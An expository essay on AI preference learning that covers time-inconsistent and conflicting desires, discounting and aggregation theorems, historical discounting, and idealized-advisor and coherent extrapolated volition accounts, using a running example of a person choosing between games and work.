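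Thoma (2020) considers the critique powerful. Infante and colleagues themselves would accept a more modest project, which they call regularisation. For example, an economist mapping unemployment has to assign every job seeker one home, though some people have two and others have none. The economist makes a more or less arbitrary choice and doesn't claim to have discovered where these people really live. Similarly, a doctor might resolve the conflicts in an unconscious patient's survey answers to choose a treatment.

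A commenter on Armstrong's plan similarly concluded that once designers have chosen a model of the person and a procedure for learning values, there are no further "actual preferences" against which the AI could check the result. This affects how the AI should respond when someone objects to their own utility function. The objection may be another mistake if the function is a discovery about the person, but if the function is a simplified summary, the objection is a reason to revise it, and nudging the person to accept the function would be hard to justify.

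### Values instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that an AI should aim to satisfy preferences. A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason. People construct their preferences from values such as honesty, health and beauty, often when they have to choose. Someone may prefer work because they promised their parents they would finish a degree, or because they admire people who make things. These reasons support different choices once the degree is finished.

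Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where they can, and then acts. Sometimes the weighing fails, as when someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom may find neither better, but not find them equally good either. A utility function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and either one number is larger or the two are equal.

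Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality. An assistant that helps someone for years has a harder job, because the person's values may change. If they change because the person has learned something, the AI can try to work out what the person would want with better information. But people's values also drift, or people deliberately take up a new way of life, and their new preferences needn't be better informed than the old ones. One response is to add up the preferences of a person's successive selves, much as Bostrom does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it's unclear how to weight these selves, and that adding up their preferences ignores what makes them one person.

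They would instead have the AI meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and when options are hard to compare, it helps them make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It respects their values, which can take priority over immediate requests, and it doesn't help them harm others. At eight in the evening, it might remind the person with the games why they wanted to work, then accept their decision.

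Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this. People who rate chatbot answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally want them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on this argument and adds that the ratings don't update as users and the world change.

Armstrong agrees that human preferences are very far from being a utility function. He still uses one because he thinks utility functions are more likely to remain stable when an AI modifies itself, and are easier to transfer from one system to another. This is an advantage if the function is good, but it would also preserve a bad one.

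Replacing preferences with the standards of a good assistant doesn't remove the conflict either. Designers still have to decide when a person's values take priority over a request for another hour of play. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should set these standards collectively, which would at least make the judgement public. Few people notice that engineers also make such a judgement when they choose a discount factor or a date for measuring preferences.

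### Preferences that form in interaction

Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. They think that all four change and that it is unclear which should have authority. Asking people about their preferences causes some of this change. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die, even though the numbers mean the same thing. After a difficult choice, they often come to like the chosen option more. So if an assistant asks the person with the games about their evening, suggests a plan and praises them for following it, it helps create the preferences it is trying to learn.

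Kanwal and Tran conclude that an AI should pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only within limits on how it changes them. They suggest five:

- It shouldn't cause too much conflict between the layers.
- The person should be able to endorse the result later.
- It shouldn't change their preferences too much or too quickly.
- It shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

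They express the limit on conflict as a budget. If D(t) is the disagreement between the layers at time t, the total

D(0) + γD(1) + γ²D(2) + …

must stay below a limit that the designers choose. An AI could meet this limit by persuading the person that work doesn't matter, which would end the conflict between wanting to play and wanting to be a worker. The limit on influence is meant to prevent this. It compares how the person's preferences develop with the AI to how they would develop under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a student, a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention can fail people whose existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

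Whether a person later endorses a choice can depend on when they are asked. If Kivetz and Keinan are right, someone may be grateful a week later to an AI that kept them working, but resent it twenty years later.

Designers could try to avoid choosing a date by requiring the AI's actions to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran discuss such a criterion, proposed by Carroll and colleagues. Doing nothing always satisfies it, and they expect it would often be the only option that does. An assistant that followed it would mostly leave the person to play the games.

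## Combining short-term and long-term desires in one objective

Suppose an assistant's designers want to count both a person's wish to play and their wish to work. An AI that maximises a single function needs one number for each option, so the designers have to combine the two desires. Often nobody chooses how to combine them, because the training data already mix the two.

### Mixing the data

Imagine someone who picks fruit over chocolate in 80% of the choices they make a week ahead but in only 20% of those they make on the spot. Under the softmax rule with α = 1, the utility of fruit minus the utility of chocolate is the natural logarithm of fruit's share divided by chocolate's. An AI that learned from both kinds of choice, without knowing which was which, would infer one of these differences:

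| Choices in the data | Fruit's share | Utility of fruit minus chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Advance choices only | 80% | 1.39 |
| Three advance choices for each on-the-spot choice | 65% | 0.62 |
| Equal numbers | 50% | 0 |
| Three on-the-spot choices for each advance choice | 35% | −0.62 |
| On-the-spot choices only | 20% | −1.39 |

A difference of 0 describes someone who doesn't mind which snack they get, but this person has a clear preference both in advance and on the spot. In the uneven mixtures, the preference the AI infers depends on how often the designers sampled each source. Phones and tills record far more on-the-spot choices than advance ones. With 99 on-the-spot choices for each advance choice, the advance choices barely affect the difference, which is −1.35.

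Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the learner's data, such as the time of choosing. They prove that when there is hidden context, the usual way of learning rewards from comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real learners have few comparisons and must generalise to new cases, which makes the underlying rule harder to see.

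Borda counts don't measure how strong a preference is. Suppose 60% of the comparisons come from evenings, when the person prefers play to work by 1 point, and 40% from mornings, when they prefer work by 10. If they always pick what they prefer at the time, play wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher utility. Averaging the utilities would instead put work ahead by 3.4 points.

The result also depends on which other options are included. Suppose someone always chooses an apple over chocolate in advance and chocolate over an apple on the spot. With equal numbers of each kind of choice, they choose each food half the time. If we add pears, which they always like slightly less than apples, they choose apples in 75% of the comparisons that include apples, and chocolate in 50% of those that include chocolate. If we instead add crisps, which they always like slightly less than chocolate,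 these percentages are reversed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each option instead of a single one. They tried this on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others whether an answer avoided complying with a harmful request. The method detected the conflict without information about which raters had used which criterion. For the snacks, it should give a wide range instead of a misleading 0. The designers could then see that the data contain a conflict, but they would still have to decide what to do about it.

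### A plan the person never carries out

If the AI knows when the person made each choice, it can learn a separate function for each desire and add them together. Pitis's example of procrastination shows how this can still go wrong. An evening of play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so its value halves with each evening of delay. An evening of work is worth 0.3 but has a discount factor of 0.9.

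| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every evening | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every evening | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play tonight, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play tonight and tomorrow, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play tonight and work every evening after that. Playing tonight is worth 0.5 and working tonight is worth 0.3. Judged from tonight, playing tomorrow is worth 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.27, and the ratio of work's value to play's grows with each later evening. But when tomorrow comes, playing that evening is again worth 0.5 and working is worth 0.3. An AI that replans each day therefore plays every day, which is the plan worth 1.00, the worst of the four.

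The person discounts each desire exponentially, so neither would cause a reversal on its own, and the inconsistency comes from adding the two. If the person had only the wish to play or only the wish to work, they would act on it every evening.

The economist Robert Strotz had described the general problem decades earlier in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He showed that someone who keeps reconsidering a plan will stick to it only if they discount every future date at one constant rate. A sum of two desires with different discount factors has no such rate. Strotz thought that people who notice they won't stick to their plans have two options. They can commit in advance, as he did by having his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, which cost him some interest. Or they can choose the best plan among those they will follow.

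In Pitis's example, choosing only among plans the person will actually follow may not help. Even if the person knows they will play tomorrow, they still prefer to play tonight, by 0.5 to 0.3. They do better if they treat tonight as a precedent, which works only as long as they believe that one lapse will lead to playing every evening. Under that belief, playing tonight is worth 1.00 in total and working is worth 3.00.

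### The same reversal in groups

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, found the same pattern when people with different discount factors choose together. In their example, Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. They share everything and choose whatever gives the highest total utility. Ten units today are worth 10 to each, for a total of 20. Fifteen units tomorrow are worth a total of 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10 today. If both options come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15.

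Jackson and Yariv suggest that motives within one person could interact in the same way. If someone had a great many motives, with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight of a good d days away would be 1/(1 + d). This is the hyperbolic weight that produced the reversal between 100 and 110 dollars.

An observer therefore couldn't tell from these choices whether the person has a single hyperbolic discount rule or many exponential motives. But the difference matters when an AI, like Evans and colleagues' program, excludes the extra weight on the present from its model of what the person wants. If that weight comes from a mixture of motives, excluding it also removes some of the influence of short-term desires that the designers may have decided to count.

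### Why fixed weights cannot work

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 gives some support to adding desires together. It assumes that each desire, and the person's overall preferences, meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. It also assumes that the person is indifferent between two options if they are equally good for every desire (Pareto indifference). Under these assumptions, the overall value must be a weighted sum of the values for each desire, plus a constant, and the weights must be the same in every situation.

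The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The units of utility are arbitrary, so giving play and work equal weight has no meaning until someone decides how a unit of play compares with a unit of work. If play counted half as much, working tonight would score 0.3 and playing 0.25, so the person would never procrastinate. Pitis also allows negative weights so that a group can go against the wishes of a sociopath, and someone might similarly want to give negative weight to a craving they reject.

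Pareto indifference is also open to doubt. A coin toss between a life of only play and a life of only work might be exactly as good for each desire as a life that mixes the two, yet many people would rather have the mixed life for certain. A weighted sum of the two desires' utilities can't represent this preference for balance.

For those who accept the assumptions, Pitis adds dynamic consistency, which means that today's preferences about tomorrow must match tomorrow's preferences. The method must also work for any set of individually consistent desires, and each desire must be able to affect the result. Pitis proves that no method meets all these conditions, because desires can have different discount factors.

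To see why, compare two plans that start with the same action tonight and differ from tomorrow on. Suppose that, judged tomorrow, the first plan is better by x for play and by y for work. With equal weights, its total advantage is x + y when the person judges it tomorrow and 0.5x + 0.9y when they judge it tonight. Consistency requires a single discount factor γ to connect the two judgements for every pair of plans:

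0.5x + 0.9y = γ(x + y)

We can construct two options, each a random choice between plans with the right probabilities, that are equally good for work but not for play. Then y is 0, so γ must be 0.5. We can also construct two that are equally good for play but not for work, which makes x 0 and requires γ to be 0.9. A single γ can meet both requirements only if both desires have the same discount factor.

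*The aggregation of preferences* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion about societies, whose preferences can be stationary (unaffected by moving all the options to a later date) only if everyone has the same constant discount rate. Designers could impose a common rate on a person's desires, but this might change what the AI recommends. If play also had a discount factor of 0.9, playing every evening would be worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.00 and working every evening would be worth 3.00. The AI would then be consistent over time, but it would recommend playing every evening.

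Using the average discount factor causes a different problem. In an example from Jackson and Yariv, one person cares only about today and another cares equally about every day, so their discount factors are 0 and 1. Someone offers each of them one more unit today, six fewer tomorrow and six more the day after. Each gains 1 by their own discount factor. With the average factor of 0.5, the change is worth 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5, so a planner who used it would reject a change they both want.

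Majority voting can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose a third person has a discount factor of 0.5, and a second offer gives two more units today, six fewer tomorrow and three more the day after. Two of the three people prefer the first offer to no change, two prefer the second offer to the first, and two prefer no change to the second offer. A person who settled conflicts between three desires in this way would be a money pump, meaning they would pay a little for each switch around the cycle and end up where they started with less money.

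Jackson and Yariv prove a general version of this result. If a group's combined utility function discounts at a constant rate and never contradicts a unanimous preference, it must use one member's discount factor. If no two members share a discount factor, the combined function must represent that one member's preferences alone.

### Weights that change with time

Pitis avoids the impossibility by letting the weights change. After each evening, the AI multiplies each desire's weight by that desire's discount factor. If play and work both start with a weight of 1, after one evening their weights are 0.5 and 0.9. On the second evening, working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the person works. Each plan is worth what it was the night before, minus the 0.5 for the evening of play that has already happened,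 so the ranking can't change.

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. The combined reward is no longer Markovian, because an evening of play counts for less on the second evening than on the first. Most standard reinforcement learning methods assume Markovian rewards, but they can still be used if the AI keeps track of one extra number for each desire, rather than everything that has happened.

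*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that makes decisions for several people with different discount factors. In its example, two hotel owners each earn 3 million dollars a year. They could pay 1 million each to expand the hotel and then earn 6 million each a year. The owner with a discount factor of 2/3 would expand at once, and the owner with a discount factor of 1/3 would never expand. Their discounted earnings have the highest sum, 14.1 million, if they wait two years before expanding, compared with 13.5 million if they never expand and 13.0 million if they expand at once.

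An AI that looked only at the current state of the hotel couldn't follow that plan reliably, because the hotel looks the same in each year of waiting. Bahmani and colleagues prove that the AI never needs to remember more than how many steps have passed. It can also find the best plan efficiently, as long as no two discount factors are extremely close. Computing power is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to combining desires this way.

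Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, derive the same changing weights for groups. They argue that Jackson and Yariv's theorem appears to rule out consistency only because its definition combines several properties:

- Time consistency means that the best plan today is still the best plan tomorrow.
- Time invariance means that people judge the future by the same rule whatever the date.
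- Stationarity means that on any given day, the ranking of two futures stays the same if both start a day later, after the same first day.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. Preferences that combine different discount factors can't be stationary, so they can't be both time-consistent and time-invariant. The person who replans every evening applies the same rule each time and never carries out the plan. If the weights change over time instead, the person carries out the plan, but only because the AI keeps measuring time from a fixed starting date.

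This distinction affects how to interpret an experiment in Jackson and Yariv's *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014). Participants chose payments for other people, with coloured tokens standing for different dates. The experimenters gave each recipient a discount factor by setting how much each colour was worth to them. Three-quarters of the participants were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. About a third maximised the total payment, while the others also cared how evenly the payments were spread, much as someone might want a balance between play and work.

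Millner and Heal object that the participants made each choice only once. To find out whether they would abandon a plan, the experimenters would have had to deliver the first payment and then ask them to choose again. The results are strong evidence that the participants' preferences weren't stationary, but little evidence of whether they were consistent over time. Millner and Heal also point to Adams and colleagues' study of household spending, which found that a single shared discount factor fitted the data badly, but that changing weights could explain much of the households' behaviour.

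### Rule by the first evening

Changing weights end the procrastination because the AI bases every later evening's recommendation on the first evening's preferences. Relative to work, play loses four-ninths of its remaining weight each day. By the eleventh evening, playing would have to be more than 200 times as enjoyable as it was on the first for the AI to recommend it, so the AI probably wouldn't recommend even a friend's birthday party.

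In this example, the weights fall whether or not the person has played. If a power cut forces them to work on the first evening, the AI won't let them play on the second to make up for it. The starting date is also arbitrary. Someone who installs the AI on Monday gets to play that day, and if they reinstall it on Thursday, they get to play on Thursday too.

Pitis considers giving every day's preferences some weight. If there is no last day, the weights must shrink towards zero for their total to stay finite, so preferences from a limited number of early days will determine nearly everything. Another idea is to ignore the date and choose the routine with the highest average value. In the example, that routine is working every evening, which is worth 3.00. But playing on the first evening would raise the plan's value to 3.20 for the person that evening and leave them no worse off later.

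One compromise is to let the person commit for a limited period and then reset the weights. On the first evening, the person values one evening of play followed by thirty of work more than working for ever, whatever happens after those thirty-one evenings. If the AI resets the weights every thirty-one evenings, the person can play once in each period.

Pitis prefers a more gradual method called historical discounting, which makes earlier preferences count for less over time. After each step, the AI updates the weight of each desire:

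new weight = η × (old weight × the desire's discount factor ÷ the overall discount factor) + (1 − η) × the weight the person gives the desire now

The number η ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how much influence past preferences keep. At η = 0 the AI considers only the person's current preferences, and at η = 1 it keeps following their preferences from the first evening.

To test this, Pitis imagines the person's tastes change over the first ten evenings. They stop wanting to play all the time and come to value occasional play, which is worth 0.5 only after a long enough break and has the same discount factor as work. The table gives the best plan for several values of η and its value to the person on the first evening.

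| η | What the person does | Value on the first evening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 evenings, then every 10 evenings | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 evenings, then every 10 evenings | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 evenings, then plays every 10 evenings | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 evenings, then plays every 10 evenings | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

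With η at 0.98, the plan's value on the first evening is only 0.002 below that of the best possible plan, and the person eventually gets the occasional play they have come to value, which never happens with η at 1. However, at 0.98 the AI still takes 50 evenings to act on the person's new tastes, which had fully changed after ten. Pitis doesn't claim to know the right value of η and leaves open how to choose the overall discount factor, which is a question about what ought to count.

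Historical discounting responds equally slowly to every change, whatever caused it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that the reason a person's moral preferences changed should determine whether an AI follows the latest ones, the earlier ones or a combination. If the person thought harder about the later cases, the AI should probably follow the later choices, but if they had stopped paying attention to some of the information, perhaps it shouldn't. It is hard to tell which happened, even with repeated records of the person's choices.

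### Whether consistency is worth its price

The play and work example gives the best argument for consistency. Every evening, the person values always working at 3.00 and always playing at 1.00. If they replan each day, they end up always playing, which is the worse option by their own standards on every one of those evenings. We can therefore conclude that something has gone wrong without choosing between the person's preferences tonight and next month.

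Millner and Heal add an argument about fairness. Ada and Bertha are twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune on their sixtieth birthday. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved. A planner who judged only the future, by the same rule as before, would divide what is left of the fortune equally, giving Ada some of Bertha's savings. Most people would find this unfair to Bertha, because Ada has already enjoyed her share. Similarly, someone who played last night can't expect the AI to ignore that when it judges what they should do tonight.

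The argument is less convincing when the people involved change. Millner and Heal also imagine a country that finds enough oil to last for generations. They predict that each generation will probably decide how much to extract based on its own views, rather than follow a plan made by people who have died. They don't claim that this would be right, but Pitis argues that a generation shouldn't be stuck with its ancestors' preferences.

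Whether an AI should hold someone to an earlier plan therefore depends partly on whether a person over time is more like the twins or the generations. Strotz favoured the comparison with generations, writing that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He nevertheless suggested trusting people to plan the rest of their lives from a couple of years ahead, when no immediate pleasure can distort their judgement. This is close to O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run criterion.

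The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* suggests a way to tell the cases apart. If someone changes so much that they have no lasting concerns, inconsistency may be inevitable. The more puzzling cases are people who keep the same concerns but make a series of choices that serves those concerns badly. The person with the games clearly belongs to the second group over a month, but might belong to the first over forty years.

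Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, question whether time inconsistency is a fault. They argue that someone who really looks ahead will care about their overall well-being on future days, not only their pleasure on each day. Tomorrow's well-being includes how the person will then feel about the day after.

Suppose today's well-being is today's pleasure, plus half of tomorrow's well-being, plus a quarter of the next day's, and so on. Tomorrow's pleasure and the next day's then both have a weight of 1/2, because the next day's counts for 1/4 directly and another 1/4 through tomorrow's well-being. Today, the person therefore treats those two days as equally important, but when tomorrow comes, they will care twice as much about that day as about the day after. This bias towards the present comes from caring about their future well-being, so an AI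 that removed it would misrepresent what they care about.

This weakens the case for treating every reversal as a mistake, but a person can have good reasons for a reversal and still end up worse off. The person who replans each evening gets 1.00 instead of 3.00, whatever the source of their preferences. It therefore seems reasonable for an AI to help them keep to a plan for a few weeks, while giving their current preferences more weight as the plan gets older. Historical discounting can do both, but someone still has to choose η, which determines how long a person must want something different before the AI changes the plan.

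## Extending the utility function beyond what the person now wants

Suppose an AI has combined the desires of the person with the games into one function that fits every choice they have ever made. Eventually the AI will encounter an option the person has never had. The function will score that option too, but the person's past choices may give no reason to trust the score.

A simulated career could let a person live as a scientist for a few hours each evening, making discoveries and believing that they are real. In ordinary life, the feeling of achievement comes with actual achievement, so the person has never had to choose between them. The table compares two utility functions, one that adds the feeling of achievement to pleasure and one that adds actual achievement.

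| Evening | Pleasure | Felt achievement | Actual achievement | Pleasure + felt | Pleasure + actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Play | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cleaning the oven | −2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Simulated career | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The two functions agree on every familiar evening, so they predict the same choices. But the first ranks the simulated career above everything else, and the second ranks it below both work and play. Any mixture of the two fits the choices equally well, so the AI couldn't learn the right mixture by watching more ordinary evenings. If a share q of the weight on achievement goes to the feeling of achievement and the rest to real achievement, the simulation scores 1.5 + 2q, which beats work whenever q is above three-quarters.

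The person may not have a view about simulated careers either. Armstrong's plan would extend their partial preferences to cover the new case, but there could be more than one way to do this. Most other proposals are based on what an improved version of the person would want, and they differ in which improvements to make.

### A better-informed version of the person

Philosophers worked on this idea long before anyone applied it to AI. Loeb (1995) explains its appeal by two intuitions: that what is good for someone should have some connection with what moves them, and that what would move them if they understood the facts is a better guide than what moves them in ignorance. For example, a thirsty person who reaches for a glass of poison, thinking it is water, doesn't want to drink the poison.

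Full-information accounts turn these intuitions into a procedure:

1. Start with the actual person.
2. Give them all the relevant facts, including a vivid sense of what it would be like to live with each option.
3. Correct their errors of reasoning.
4. Ask what they now want.

Richard Brandt defended a theory of this kind in 1979, in which a person's utility depends on how far the desires of their fully informed self are satisfied. Peter Railton changed the theory so that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, thinking about my situation, would want me to want it, as Shemmer (2011) states his view in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. The change matters because the two selves have different needs. A fully informed student already knows the exam date and has no wish to look it up, but would want the actual student to do so. Rosati (1995) calls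 the informed self an "Ideal Advisor".

Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He says such a definition must answer several questions, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. He also concedes that his theory comes uncomfortably close to implying that different things would have been valuable if people had had different dispositions. If it does imply this, an AI that can influence people could make its job easier by changing what they are disposed to value.

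Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* closes the loophole by basing the answer on the person as they are at one moment. If a pill made them want to kill people, killing would still be wrong by the standard they had before they took it. The designers then have to choose that moment, as in Armstrong's plan.

The philosopher David Enoch doubts that someone who thinks desires determine what is good has any reason to improve their desires. He compares desires to a watch, in a passage quoted in Gwern's online essay *Against utilitarianism*. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If whatever the watch showed were automatically the right time, a flat battery wouldn't matter.

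One answer is that people want things as they believe them to be, and those beliefs can be false. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. She wants the marriage she imagines, and better information would show her that she can't have it. This justifies correcting her beliefs about the marriage, but not making her calmer, kinder or more consistent, as many accounts of the ideal self also do.

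### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied a similar idea to a superintelligent AI. In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. A Fred who knew where the diamond was would be so much like the real one that we hardly notice we are imagining someone else. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and we want to know how he would program an AI. He would need years of education first, and the different people he might become in those years would probably write different programs.

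Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what humankind would want after four changes:

- We knew more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- We thought faster, and so found better ways to get what we want.
- We were more the people we wished we were. If Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own, the AI doesn't count the murder as part of his volition.
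- We had grown up farther together, since people form their values by arguing and living with others, not alone in a padded cell.

The third change puts wishes about wishes first, so it largely decides the case of the person with the games before the extrapolation starts.

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far the AI should trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

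As distance and spread grow, recommendations should lose force faster than warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. This is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Yudkowsky was no longer sure by the time he published the essay that these rules belonged in the AI's initial program, but he did want the AI to stop, or call a programmer, if people's volitions turned out too chaotic to extrapolate.

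In the later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky writes that if nearly everyone's extrapolated self wants not to be killed but these selves disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and leave the toppings alone. He adds that if someone's preferences among three toppings run in a circle, the AI could still give them whichever they would pick from all three, or what they would ask for after learning about the circle, and could at least make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

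He now thinks CEV is far too difficult a goal for the first advanced AI, partly because even "know more" needs a lot of interpretation. He never recommended that people use the method on each other. In his 2004 essay he writes that we shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because we are bad at it and too fond of interfering in other people's lives.

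Christiano proposes leaving more of the procedure to the person. Their utility function would be whatever they would write down after deliberating for a very long time, in safety and with all the computing power they needed. The AI would act on its best guess about the outcome without having to run the deliberation, and would improve the guess as it learned more, just as a mathematician can have good reasons to expect a result before proving it. The designers would no longer need a list of improvements, but they would still choose who starts the deliberation and in what state of mind.

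### Everyday wants and distant ideals

That choice of starting point can change the result. Armstrong's essay *CEV* considers how well we could predict the behaviour of a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and a libertarian from their beliefs alone. We could predict little about how they behave at home, where any of them might be rude or kind, but more about how they vote and donate. If each had complete power over the universe, their ideals would determine nearly everything, and each would probably create a world that the others would find hellish.

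An example shows why this is a problem for CEV. Suppose a new community centre would give two neighbours everyday benefits worth 9 points to each. It would also move society slightly towards the first neighbour's ideal and away from the second's, which is worth 1 point to the first and −1 to the second. The centre is therefore worth 10 to the first and 8 to the second, so both want it. If reflection makes their ideals ten times as important to them and leaves their everyday wants unchanged, the centre becomes worth 19 to the first and −1 to the second, so the second no longer wants it.

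Armstrong therefore suggests first finding out what people agree on, then extrapolating only that. The neighbours would get their community centre. But people can also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate far enough to discover which of our ordinary practices will one day horrify us as slavery does now, and an AI that began from the consensus of a slave-owning society might never extrapolate far enough to reject slavery.

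A reply below Armstrong's essay, apparently from Yudkowsky, argues that the extrapolation should mostly avoid abstract ideals. The AI would model someone who expects the same things to happen as the AI does, and work out how they would respond to particular situations they might live through. It wouldn't tell a fundamentalist that God doesn't exist and then model them shouting at it. Asked whether this had always been the plan, the writer said they hadn't formulated the issue explicitly before and were still unsure how to balance people's urges against what they say.

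Some ideals might also disappear once people knew more. In a discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, one participant denies that all human values converge on reflection. Another replies that a Catholic and a utilitarian might still agree, because Catholicism rests on false beliefs and the Catholic would abandon it on reflection. This reply helps only where the disagreement is about facts. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* is fairly hopeful about the values that even powerful and ruthless people would end up with, but allows that humans may diverge radically as they reflect and change themselves.

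The same difficulty can arise within one person. The person who plays the games wants company, sleep and a decent dinner in both the evening and the morning. If the AI extrapolates from what they want on ordinary evenings, it may arrive at better games with better friends, and perhaps the simulated career. If it extrapolates from their wish to be someone who works, it may arrive at a life of scholarship in which a simulated discovery is worthless.

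### Comparing lives from the inside

An ideal adviser has to compare the different lives a person could lead, and some philosophers doubt that anyone could do this. Norlin (1995) sets out Rosati's version of the argument. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change your tastes, but choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of resolute insensitivity changes what you are able to appreciate. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

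Rosati also asks why the actual person should listen to the adviser. Suppose someone freely points out their friends' faults. The adviser needs empathy to understand how this hurts, and may then advise the person to stop. But if the person has no empathy, they may care no more about this advice than someone who hates chocolate cares about the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate.

Sobel (1994) concludes in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. In Gwern's reconstruction of his argument, every way of informing the adviser fails. If the adviser doesn't live through a life, it misses what only experience can reveal. If it lives through many lives in turn, its memories of earlier lives affect how it experiences later ones, so it can't know what falling in love is like for someone who has known no other life. If it forgets each life before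 starting the next, it must remember them all at the end to compare them, and it may judge a life quite differently in memory than it did while living it.

Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), also worries that the limitations these accounts remove help to shape how we value things. Someone with unlimited time and perfect memory might see no point in a degree, or in a game that takes forty hours to finish, and it isn't obvious why their indifference should count for a person with limited time and an imperfect memory.

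Several replies lower the standard the adviser has to meet. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to an adviser who knows everything about the options, and that she might accept one who knew everything the person was capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's complaint about authority by treating people's personal ideals as part of what motivates them now, so that an adviser can draw on those ideals. Gwern thinks Sobel's argument assumes that the adviser never makes a mistake, and that no method of making moral decisions could meet that standard. Another defender compares judging lives with judging ice cream, which people do reliably though not precisely.

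These replies work better for designing an AI than for defining a person's good. A definition has to be right in every case, but an AI's designers could settle for a procedure that usually does better than the person's present guesses. A rough comparison of two lives may be accurate enough for such a procedure.

The AI could also model many versions of the person, extrapolated from different dates and along different paths, and let them bargain, so that it doesn't rely on one adviser. Bostrom suggested a similar parliament for people unsure which moral theory is true. Each member has limited influence and can use more of it on the questions they care about most.

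The outcome depends heavily on the bargaining rules. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in one version, in which a randomly chosen member decides everything if bargaining fails. Suppose one member in a hundred would enjoy making the rest miserable, and that this would be 100 times as bad for each of the others as getting their own way would be good. Failed bargaining is then worth about 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to each of them, so they would do better to give that member everything it asked for in return for being left alone.

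### The order in which someone learns

Two versions of a person can end up with different values even if they learn the same things. For example, suppose someone's leaning is scored from 0, for a life of play, to 1, for a life of work, and they start undecided at 0.5. They read two persuasive books, one for each side, and each book moves them halfway from their current position to its own end of the scale. They end at 0.625 if they read the book for work last, and at 0.375 if they read the book for play last.

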